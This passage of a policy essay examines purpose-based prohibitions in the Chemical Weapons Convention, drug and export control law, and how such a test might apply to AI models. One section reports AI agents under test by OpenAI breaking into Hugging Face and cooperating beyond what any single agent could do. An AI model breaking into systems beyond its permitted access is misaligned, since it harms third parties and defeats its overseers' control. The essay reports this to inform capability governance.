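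The argument about lethality fails because the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical includes chemicals that cause "temporary incapacitation". Russia could make a much better argument, that freeing hostages is law enforcement. The dispute would then be about the types-and-quantities condition, and whether an opioid aerosol is a type of chemical that fits police work.

Governments that read the exception broadly can cite its wording. It permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so police may apparently use chemicals for other tasks too, and the phrase doesn't limit them to tear gas. Governments that read it narrowly can reply that the treaty defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose effects wear off quickly, and that this definition would be pointless if police could use anything. But the treaty also uses that definition in its ban on using such agents in war,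 which weakens the reply. Under either reading, police may not use Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, because the rules for that schedule allow only research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses.

The strongest reason for a narrow reading is that an aerosol able to knock out hostage-takers in a theatre would also knock out soldiers in a bunker. A state could develop it, load it into munitions and train people to use it, while calling all of this police work.

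Survivors and victims' relatives took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the court found that the authorities were entitled to use the gas but that Russia had violated the right to life through its poor planning of the rescue. It ordered Russia to pay about 1.25 million euros, as The Moscow Times (2011) reported. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its ruling did not settle whether the aerosol was a chemical weapon.

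### The 2021 decision on aerosols

An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for each patient and watch their breathing, but police who pump the same drug into a hall cannot. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that drugs of this kind can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because aerosols spread unevenly, people respond differently and police need the drugs to work fast. *The Blurred Lines* describes an experiment on mice in which the concentration of fentanyl that killed half the animals was less than 40 per cent higher than the concentration that halved their breathing rate. Results in mice do not transfer directly to people, but concentrations could easily vary by that much between two parts of a hall.

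On 1 December 2021 the OPCW's member states acted on this advice. Their decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), concerns chemicals that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord. It provides that using them as aerosols "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

The decision does not name any chemicals. It applies only when a state claims a law enforcement purpose for using a chemical of this kind as an aerosol, so it does not affect an opioid in a hospital drip or a sedative dart. It does not cover tear gas either, because tear gas mainly irritates the eyes and airways. But a state that keeps an opioid aerosol for ending sieges can no longer rely on the law enforcement exception, and the stock is a chemical weapon unless the state has another permitted purpose for it. Under the decision, munitions specifically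 designed to release such aerosols would also be chemical weapons.

Because the understanding rests on current science, the decision calls for the advisory board to report on the subject at every review conference, at a minimum. If someone developed a safe sleeping gas, states would have a reason to reopen the question.

OPCW (2021) lists 52 countries that co-sponsored the decision, including the United States, Australia and Switzerland. In a statement the OPCW published later, Switzerland (2022) regretted that consensus did not seem possible and requested a roll-call vote. Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021) quotes the US State Department as saying the vote was 85 to 10 in favour. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained, explaining that it did not oppose the decision's aim and was acting on a principle of procedural and substantive integrity.

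Russia voted against the decision, and its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision contradicted the convention and failed to specify which chemicals it covered. He put their number at about 10,000, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields. That number is largely irrelevant, since the decision does not restrict agricultural or pharmaceutical uses. Naming the chemicals would also have encouraged the use of unlisted substitutes, because fentanyl has many chemical relatives.

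Shulgin's claim that the decision contradicts the convention deserves more attention. An amendment to the convention fails if a single party votes against it, and ten parties voted against this text. Supporters answer that the Conference of the States Parties may decide any question related to the convention, and that it was interpreting the law enforcement exception without changing it. This answer is reasonable, but interpreting the exception is hard to distinguish from amending it when some governments believed that it allowed the practice in question. Shulgin predicted that the decision would have no political or practical consequences, so Russia may well not consider itself bound by it.

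Even so, the decision makes relabelling harder. The State Department argued that it would stop countries from hiding offensive work "under the guise of doing so for law enforcement". If inspectors found shells filled with an opioid aerosol, the accusing governments would not have to disprove a claim that the shells were for police use, because the Conference has already rejected that claim as a legal excuse.

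### Tear gas in Ukraine

The treaty allows police to fire tear gas at rioters, but Article I forbids states to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Article II defines a riot control agent as any unlisted chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends.

There are two reasons to ban tear gas in war, even though it rarely kills and armies may lawfully use high explosives. First, soldiers can use the gas together with other weapons. Ukraine alleges that Russian forces regularly use it to drive troops out of trenches and buildings into the open, where they can be shot. Second, soldiers under a gas attack cannot tell at once which gas it is, and may assume it is lethal.

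States have to declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much of each, so a warehouse full of tear gas grenades is poor evidence of an unlawful purpose. The treaty bans using these agents as a "method of warfare" but doesn't define the term, and the United States has long claimed a right to use tear gas in some defensive situations in war, such as controlling rioting prisoners. The ban clearly covers dropping tear gas on enemy soldiers in a trench.

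The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that samples from Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas. By November 2025 Ukraine had reported over 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. A year later Ukraine put the figure at 14,000 and said troops had needed medical attention in 3,000 cases. Outsiders have checked only a handful of these incidents.

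On 17 November 2026, a week before the annual conference of OPCW members, Ukraine released a national report on a grenade that a drone dropped on Ukrainian troops near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes it as the first investigation to connect the tear gas with the Russian military.

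The report's conclusion is based partly on samples from the scene, in which two OPCW-designated laboratories found CS. Investigators also found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that, they say, shows the grenade falling. They traced this type of grenade to a state-owned Russian arms factory, which sends it to a military arsenal that supplies units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

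The laboratory results are the strongest part of this evidence because they do not depend on trusting Ukraine's analysis. The identification of the attackers depends much more on Ukraine's own work. The OPCW's staff gave expert help and, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, confirmed that the investigators' methodology met their standards, but the OPCW has not itself named Russia as the attacker.

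Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected the accusations as "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated", according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Vivdych's (2026) *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* reports that he also claimed the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If the post were fabricated, the laboratory results would still be valid, but Ukraine would lose important evidence connecting the gas to a Russian drone.

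Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. RIA Novosti's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026) reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces used munitions containing chloropicrin in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Armies used chloropicrin as a choking gas in the First World War, and farmers now use it to fumigate soil. It is on Schedule 3, so it cannot count as a riot control agent, and filling munitions with it would be a more serious breach than using tear gas.

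Russia asked the OPCW for technical assistance in July 2025, and Tarabrin says Russia has supplied photographs and video. The OPCW had earlier found both countries' allegations insufficiently substantiated, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Постпред РФ при ОЗХО заявил о частом применении Киевом химоружия* (2025). Ukraine has since strengthened its case about one attack with results from designated laboratories. Russia's allegations need the same kind of testing before they deserve similar weight.

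Russia denies the Illinka attack and has not defended the grenade as a policing measure, so the law enforcement exception is not in dispute there. The exception still matters because it allows factories to make tear gas grenades. If Ukraine's account of the supply chain is correct, a product that police may lawfully use became unlawful on its way to the front, where no OPCW inspector was likely to see it.

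### Epibatidine and the two conventions

Alexei Navalny survived the Novichok poisoning of 2020 and died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from him. This toxin comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia.

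In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments describe the presence of the toxin as conclusively confirmed, but poisoning only as "highly likely" to be the cause of death. They told the OPCW's director-general that Russia had breached the chemical convention, and accused Russia of violating the biological convention too.

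Russia sent the OPCW a note dismissing "absurd insinuations", according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) reports that Tarabrin also argued that the OPCW has no legal authority to discuss such toxins, because only the biological convention applies to them.

The text of the chemical convention contradicts him. Its definition of a toxic chemical covers all chemicals with the relevant effects "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Epibatidine acts chemically on the nervous system and can kill, so it meets the definition whether it is extracted from a frog or synthesized. Schedule 1 also lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Governments declare both to the OPCW, which would make little sense if toxins were outside its remit and it could not discuss them.

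The United States (2026) made the comparison with saxitoxin in its reply to Russia, and added that chemists can make epibatidine from ingredients on general sale. The negotiating history supports the same conclusion, since the Soviet Union itself had agreed by late 1989 that the chemical treaty should cover the most dangerous toxins.

Russia is right that the biological convention covers toxins, but the chemical convention can cover them too. Article XIII of the chemical convention preserves the parties' obligations under the biological one, which makes most sense if the drafters expected the two to overlap. Epibatidine is not on any of the chemical convention's schedules, but that affects only the duties to make declarations and admit inspectors. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the British envoy Rampling thanked the director-general for confirming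 that epibatidine falls under the chemical convention.

Under the biological convention, the five governments could complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia has a veto there and would see the evidence they had to submit. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* suggests that this may be why they announced steps only under the chemical convention. Accepting Tarabrin's argument would move the case away from an organization that has laboratories and gives no state a veto, and place it under a treaty that has no laboratories or inspectors of its own.

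In October 2026 OPCW staff proposed a network of laboratories for analysing toxins, according to the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The Executive Council backed the plan unanimously, but Russia had no seat on the Council, so the vote does not mean that Russia has dropped its objection.

### Inferring purpose without a confession

Investigators usually have to infer purpose from circumstances. Nobody has published an order to poison Navalny, for example, or to drop tear gas at Illinka. A circumstance is good evidence of a prohibited purpose only if it would be unusual in lawful work.

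The amount held is the treaty's own indicator of purpose, but it reveals little about tear gas, which police forces buy in bulk. It also helps little with assassinations. Epibatidine is about 200 times as potent as morphine, according to a toxicologist cited by Kyiv Post, so the small amount an ordinary pharmacology laboratory might hold could be enough for a murder.

A chemical's form and means of delivery often reveal more about its purpose. Hospitals keep opioids in ampoules and have no use for a tank of opioid aerosol connected to a ventilation system. The 2021 decision turned this kind of evidence into a rule, so aerosol delivery alone now defeats a claim of law enforcement. In the trench near Illinka, delivery by drone left little doubt about the purpose, and the remaining dispute is over whose drone it was.

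Secrecy is fairly weak evidence of a prohibited purpose. The Russian authorities withheld the composition of the Moscow aerosol even from doctors treating the hostages, but police forces often hide their methods, and biodefence laboratories have reasons to hide their work. Concealment matters more where the treaty requires disclosure. A laboratory that secretly makes a Schedule 1 chemical has broken a rule even if the work is protective, but it may have no duty to report making epibatidine.

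A research record can show what scientists were trying to achieve, but people may read the same paper in opposite ways. In 2013 and 2014, GosNIIOKhT, a Russian state institute for organic chemistry that helped develop Novichok, published two papers on epibatidine. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, reports that one was about making the substance and the other about testing it on animals. The second paper's title presented epibatidine as a non-opioid painkiller.

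The Insider considers the painkiller a pretext. The second paper, it says, has only a few lines on pain relief and is mostly about poisonous effects, ways of giving the substance and how to detect it in blood. Alexander Polupan, a doctor who treated Navalny after the 2020 poisoning, told the outlet that the research seemed mainly concerned with toxicity and detection. An unnamed Russian chemist thought the institute wanted to know how long the poison could be traced.

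That reading is possible, but the paper alone does not establish it. Drug developers have to find out how toxic a candidate is and how much of it reaches the blood, so they need a way to measure it in plasma. The paper's title describes it as analytical support for preclinical trials, and a long section on measurement would be normal in such a paper. Researchers elsewhere had also studied epibatidine as a starting point for painkillers, and found its toxicity a serious obstacle. The paper was published openly, which is unusual for a weapons project, although a painkiller study would also be a convenient cover for one.

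The institute's history makes the suspicion more reasonable. Evidence of what happened next would be more useful than another reading of the paper, because a real painkiller project would probably have gone on to look for a dose that relieved pain safely, or for a less poisonous relative of the toxin. The papers appeared about ten years before Navalny died, so at most they show that Russian scientists knew how to make and detect epibatidine, not who decided to use it.

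Proving purpose is generally easier after an attack. If the five governments' laboratory results are right, a prisoner in an Arctic colony had a frog toxin in his body, and hardly any permitted purpose could explain that. An inspector who found a vial of the toxin in a laboratory before the poisoning would have had to choose between two plausible explanations, one permitted and one prohibited.

### Who decides

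No single body decides all of these questions:

| Question | Who can answer it | What can block an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which chemical was it? | OPCW staff and designated laboratories | No access to samples |
| Who used it? | National investigators, or the OPCW if its members agree | Disputes over the OPCW's authority |
| Is a state hiding something on its territory? | OPCW inspectors, after another state's request | No state has ever requested such an inspection |
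| Has a state broken the treaty? | The Conference of the States Parties | Too few votes |
| What binding measures follow? | The UN Security Council | A veto |

Identifying the chemical is usually the least political part of these disputes. After the Novichok poisonings of 2018 and 2020, the OPCW confirmed which kind of agent had been used, but it did not formally find Russia in violation. In the epibatidine case, the five governments announced results from their own laboratories. Russia would find it harder to dispute a finding by OPCW laboratories, although Tarabrin's legal objection would apply to that finding too.

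A government can also question another through the OPCW. Rampling told the Executive Council in March 2026 that Russia had to answer the questions put to it under Article IX about epibatidine. The same article provides for inspections that the accused state must accept. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection would probably find nothing in this case, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and its staff could have removed the traces before inspectors arrived.

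For Ukraine, the next question is whether the OPCW will identify the attackers itself. On 25 November 2026, 34 of its 193 members and the European Union called for this, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. That is a small share, but the 2018 decision that let the OPCW name attackers needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, as Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) explains, and it passed with 82. Russia cannot veto such a decision, but it can lobby against it and refuse to cooperate afterwards.

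Governments that already consider the case proved can act alone. Britain has sanctioned two Russian researchers over the development of epibatidine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 and failed to win it back in 2024 and 2025. The OPCW's Conference could also suspend some of Russia's rights as a member, but only the Security Council can impose measures that bind every state, and Russia can veto them.

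## What drug and export controls show about lists and catch-all rules

Investigators have caught only a few governments breaking the weapons conventions, too few to show how well lists and broader rules hold up over time. Drug and export controls offer more evidence because dealers and smugglers constantly try to evade them for profit. In both fields, governments began with lists and added broader rules when people found ways around the lists.

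### Listing drugs one at a time

Most countries ban drugs by naming them. An expert body studies a substance, a minister or agency adds it to a schedule, and selling it becomes a crime. The UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 work in much the same way. The World Health Organization assesses a drug, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, votes on whether to list it. In March 2025 the Commission listed six substances.

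Producers bring out new drugs much faster than that. Officials call them new psychoactive substances, which broadly means drugs that reached the market without being on either convention's lists. By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 of them to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026). Preliminary reports for 2025 and 2026 include 110 that nobody had reported before. The *World Drug Report 2026* (UNODC, 2026) puts the number on the world market in 2024 at 755, of which 118 were new. European authorities are monitoring about 1,050 and found 50 new ones in 2025, according to Euronews (2026).

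The running totals include many drugs that have since disappeared, because a new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average. Listing a drug may shorten that time. The European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026* describes a "reactive replacement strategy" in which producers switch ingredients and sell newer drugs to evade controls. A list can therefore drive every drug it names off the market without reducing the number of drugs on sale.

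### The American analogue law

The US Congress tried to cover unlisted substitutes for controlled drugs in advance with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. As most courts read it, the act treats an unlisted drug like one on the strictest schedule if its chemical structure and its actual or claimed effect are both "substantially similar" to those of a drug on one of the two strictest schedules, and somebody intends it for human consumption.

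The last condition is a purpose test, which sellers tried to evade by selling stimulant powders as "bath salts" or plant food, in packets marked "not for human consumption". Prosecutors could often rebut these labels with evidence of what a seller had told customers.

Similarity was harder to prove, because chemists have no agreed measure of it. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the act too vague to apply to the drug alphaethyltryptamine, after experts disagreed about whether it resembled a listed one. A jury's verdict that a drug is an analogue does not bind the next jury, so prosecutors have to prove it again at every trial. Kaplow expected standards to create this kind of repeated work, and the authorities went on listing drugs individually.

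Courts also have to decide what a seller must know to be convicted under the act. Stephen McFadden sold bath salts to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia. Some of his labels carried the usual warning against human consumption, and others listed banned chemicals and said the product contained none of them. In recorded phone calls, he compared his powders to cocaine and crystal meth. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that it could convict him if he knowingly sold a substance with similar effects for people to consume.

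In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show either that the seller knew the law controlled his product, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance he had and what made it an analogue, even if he thought it was legal. A chemist who designs a drug to fall just outside the schedules is therefore easy to convict, since he knows its structure and effects. A shopkeeper who sells sealed packets and asks no questions is harder to convict, and prosecutors may have to rely on evidence such as secret deliveries or evasive answers to the police.

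The Federal Analogue Act interferes fairly little with research, because a laboratory that tests an analogue on cells does not intend anyone to consume it. The act did not stop manufacturers from replacing banned drugs with new ones, since most of the growth in new drugs came decades after it passed in 1986. Its effect on supply is almost impossible to measure, because nobody knows how many more new drugs would have appeared without it.

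### Listing all the relatives of fentanyl

In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily placed every unlisted "fentanyl-related substance" on the strictest schedule. It defined these substances by specified changes to the fentanyl molecule, much as the chemical weapons schedules define families of chemicals. China adopted a class-wide ban in May 2019, and Congress made the American one permanent in July 2025. Prosecutors no longer had to argue that a substance was similar to a listed drug, because a chemist could check whether the molecule fitted the definition.

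The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police and customs encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by about 90 per cent between 2016–17 and 2018–19. It found only a handful of federal prosecutions that relied on the new listing. The timing suggests that the listing deterred some producers, but the trade was changing anyway. Chinese firms that sold by post were losing ground to Mexican groups, which mostly made fentanyl itself, a drug that had been on the schedules for decades. The listing may well have removed fentanyl-related substances from the market, but American deaths involving synthetic opioids still rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 70,000 in 2021.

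The class-wide listing has no condition about human consumption, so it burdened researchers more than the analogue act did. Researchers needed the strictest type of registration to study any of these molecules, even ones that might be harmless or useful. Early tests by the US Food and Drug Administration reportedly found at least one molecule that acted like naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The 2025 law made registration easier for some researchers.

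Nitazenes are opioids with a different molecular framework from fentanyl, so the fentanyl definition does not cover them. Swiss chemists first made them in the 1950s, and dealers began selling them widely around 2019. Reuters reports that they were tied to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times the previous year's number. UNODC reports that one of them, protodesnitazene, has been found in nine countries on five continents.

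In most of Europe, the Taliban's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies, which threatened the supply of heroin, is a more likely cause of the spread of nitazenes than the fentanyl bans. The timing fits the fentanyl bans, but fentanyl never had a large market there. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Orphines, another family of opioids, are already among the new drugs spreading between continents, though it is too early to say whether they are replacing nitazenes.

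### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, bans making or supplying, for human consumption, any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", unless an exemption applies. It does not define these substances by their molecular structure. The exemptions cover alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the older Misuse of Drugs Act, as well as activities such as health care and research. In effect, Parliament listed what was allowed. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

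The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 retailers had stopped selling psychoactive substances within six months, and that police had closed 31 specialist head shops. Police reported 492 arrests in that period, and there were about 270 prosecutions in all. Open sales had largely ended, but street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids were at least as common in prisons as before.

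Sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, tried relabelling by claiming the exemption for medicines. The Court of Appeal rejected this claim for canisters that were not made for medical use and that the sellers meant purely for recreation. The purpose test worked well here because a stock of party canisters is hard to explain as a medical supply.

Even under a catch-all ban, prosecutors need something like a list, because forensic scientists have to match a seized drug to a reference sample. If nobody has tested the compound before, prosecutors also need laboratory evidence that it is psychoactive. Supplying a new drug is illegal from its first day on sale, but it takes time to gather the evidence to prove a case.

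The review found no evidence that the act had harmed research or other exempt activities. Its conclusions about the act's benefits were more cautious, because the ban applied to the whole UK at once, leaving no comparison group, and the government soon moved some of the most common drugs to the Misuse of Drugs Act. The Scottish retail trade had also almost disappeared before the act took effect, after a police operation in October 2015. Shops in Northern Ireland had stopped selling the drugs after officials used consumer protection law against them. Use of new psychoactive substances fell considerably among adults in general, and the review concluded that the act might be largely responsible, but it did not find that overall drug use had fallen. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

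New drugs also kept appearing. One explanation in the review is that the Misuse of Drugs Act has heavier penalties, so producers still gain by staying off its list. Another is that producers design drugs for a world market and pay little attention to British law. If the first explanation is right, a catch-all does not remove the incentive to replace listed items with unlisted ones as long as the list carries heavier penalties.

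The Home Office concluded in its review that the act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), Transform, a charity that campaigns for drug law reform, called the review an admission of extensive failure. The evidence supports the Home Office on high-street sales and Transform on the supply of new drugs.

### Export lists and the duty to ask

Export controls start from lists too. A government lists dual-use goods by technical specification, such as machine tools above a certain precision, and exporters need a licence to send them abroad. A weapons programme can get round the list by ordering a machine just below the specification, or ordinary pumps and valves that are unlisted.

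Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told them that it is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. Exporters who know of such a purpose themselves must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The article also covers some military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

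Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations contains similar rules. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that they apply to any item, and to help from US persons, when there is "knowledge" of a possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the US definition, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding awkward questions.

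The power to inform an exporter solves much of the problem of proof. Suppose an intelligence service learns that a dairy equipment company in another country is buying for a germ weapons plant. Officials can tell the supplier that its next shipment needs a licence, and a prosecutor then only has to prove that the supplier received the message and shipped without one. The government does not have to publish what it knows, which was the difficulty with putting Novichoks on a public list. But the power only works on suppliers within the government's reach, and a buyer can look elsewhere. Nobody can count the purchases that buyers abandoned, so there is less evidence of the catch-all's overall effect than there is for drug laws.

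### Chips for training AI models

American export lists restrict sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models. By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies appeared to be renting time on the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how those countries rose in the rankings of chip importers as data centres were built there to serve Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules.

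On 13 May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement that applied the Part 744 catch-all to the supply and use of advanced chips for AI training (BIS, 2025). A supplier may need a licence to provide such chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same test applies to data centres that already have the chips and to Americans who assist the training. The statement also warns that foreign firms could end up on the Entity List, a blacklist for American exports, even if they break no rule.

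The statement was guidance and created no new regulation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that it still mattered, because it gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger the existing licence requirement. But the test is hard to apply, because a chip supplier has to know what someone will do with a model that does not exist yet, and the customer may not have decided.

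A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely avoids that question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule applies whether or not the computing power has a weapons purpose. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model.

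Under the rule, BIS also addresses splitting by adding up computing power across "linked" data centres that share work as one system. A company could perhaps still rent from several unconnected centres, but training one large model across them would be slower and more awkward. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier cannot safely claim ignorance. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a presumption that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve.

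Purpose still matters in one exception, which covers computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, so a general-purpose AI model that also recommends products would not qualify.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule removed an entry for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the export list. That entry belonged to a Biden-era regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce. It is less clear whether BIS still treats the May 2025 statement as current guidance. But the statement's legal force always came from Part 744, so an exporter who knows his chips will train a model for a weapons programme still needs a licence. For large amounts of rented computing,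 the new rule will usually apply first because it is easier to prove where a customer is headquartered than what it intends.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has statutory authority for all of the new rule, since the agency had supported a bill to grant it such powers that Congress did not pass. National Law Review reports that BIS also considers renting chips to Chinese companies to have been a violation since 2023, which surprised companies that thought it was legal. An agency can close a gap within months by interpreting a broad rule quickly, but honest companies may not know what is legal.

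### From dealers and exporters to states

These lessons apply most directly to the national laws that a weapons treaty requires its parties to pass. Companies that sell chemicals or computing have premises, bank accounts and reputations to lose, so a catch-all rule is likely to change what they do, as the British act changed what shops did. It is less likely to stop a secret weapons laboratory, just as a complete ban did not stop the drug trade in prisons.

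How quickly drug dealers switch to new substances is a poor guide to what governments will do under a treaty that combines a purpose test with a list. Dealers switch largely because the new drug is legal to sell or carries a lighter penalty. A government gains much less from an unlisted nerve agent, because the purpose test already bans it and the schedules mainly add reporting and inspection. The drug figures are a better guide to a treaty with only a list.

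The limits in *McFadden* apply only partly to treaties. American courts require knowledge because they send people to prison, and jailing a shopkeeper for an innocent mistake would be unfair. A government can hardly claim not to know what its own weapons laboratory is making, but it may not know what a private company on its territory is doing. A treaty would have to specify how much effort the government must make to find out.

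No international body can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, as BIS can. OPCW staff may ask a government about a chemical, but they cannot order it to apply for a licence, and that government may be the one with the weapons programme. Other governments can refuse to sell that government what it needs, so a treaty could ask its parties to adopt catch-all rules like Article 4.

The drug conventions offer one encouraging precedent for treaty lists. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on new entries every year, and under the 1961 convention a simple majority of those voting is enough. A yearly vote is quicker than the 27 months it took to list the Salisbury agent, but still slow for products that last less than two years.

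## What a purpose test would apply to in AI

The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to a class of things, toxic chemicals. Britain's catch-all drug law likewise applies to psychoactive substances, and catch-all export controls apply to items that somebody supplies. An AI prohibition with a purpose test would also need a class, and its drafters have no obvious candidate.

### Looking for a counterpart to "toxic chemical"

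Toxic chemicals are a scientifically defined class, and the Chemical Weapons Convention presumes that they are weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. This presumption burdens only people who hold toxic chemicals, and most of them, such as waterworks managers, can easily explain why they have them.

AI has no agreed boundary of this sort. Experts who met in 2024 to discuss scientific advice for the biological convention heard that there is "no official definition of AI", according to InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024). Drafters could apply a purpose test to all AI models, to models that have shown a dangerous capability in tests, or to deployed systems.

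A purpose test that applied to all AI models would cover even spam filters and chess programs. Every developer, and every hobbyist with a downloaded model, would be presumed to hold a weapon unless they had a permitted purpose for it. Nearly all of them would have one, but officials could not check so many explanations. They would probably ignore most models, much as many governments neglected the purpose test for unlisted chemicals.

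A class based on measured capability is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a toxic chemical. The threshold could be whether a model can give a chemistry graduate enough help to make a nerve agent. The few companies whose models crossed it would have to justify holding them, with no obligation on the makers of spam filters.

A model's capability is hard to measure because it varies with how testers set the model up, just as a chemical's harm varies with the dose and the way it enters the body. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to agents that used a very large amount of reasoning effort. The agents also cooperated, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of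 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. A test of a single copy with modest reasoning effort might have put the same model outside the class.

Capability tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, therefore prefer to set the threshold by the number of calculations used to train a model, and mention that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵. Calculations are easy to count, but they are only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so experts would have to keep revising the figure. They suggest using capability tests to do so, but this would bring back some of the difficulty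 of measuring capabilities.

The purpose of a deployed system is easier to judge than that of an undeployed one because it has customers, instructions and tools. But a test limited to deployed systems would miss a model that an army trained to design nerve agents and kept on a server until it was wanted. The chemical weapons ban avoids a similar gap by covering development and stockpiling as well as use. A test limited to deployed systems would also have missed the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, which was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

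Measured capability seems the best of these choices, since it excludes harmless software but covers dangerous models before release. Drafters would have to specify the test conditions, including how much computing power testers may use and whether copies of the model may work together.

### Why "peaceful purposes" could excuse almost everything

A company with a general-purpose AI model can truthfully claim several of the chemical treaty's permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and research, even if the model is very dangerous.

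A claim about purpose is easier to test for chemicals because a holder can divide a stock between uses, as with the chlorine cylinder that soldiers took from the waterworks. A model's weights can help a student and a poisoner at the same time without being used up. A treaty that judged a model by its main purpose would always clear the company, but if one prohibited use were enough to ban the model, no company could keep a general-purpose AI model after a single customer had misused it.

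Drafters could avoid both results by applying the test to something smaller than the model, such as a customer's account, a modified copy or a single job. A copy that runs inside a weapons laboratory has a fairly clear purpose even if the original model was built for no particular use. Drafters would still have to decide whether the developer's, the deployer's or the user's purpose counts.

The exception for protective work would also cover a great deal. AI companies have their models attempt computer break-ins in tests to decide which safeguards the models need. A company can therefore honestly cite protection as its reason both for having a model that can hack and for making it hack. American officials defended their plan for a modified strain of anthrax in much the same way.

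### Counterparts to types and quantities

To check a claimed purpose, AI inspectors would need evidence comparable to a chemical's type and quantity. They could look at who receives a model, what data its developers trained it on, whether the developers specialised it, which safeguards they removed and how widely they run it. Some of these facts reveal much more about purpose than others.

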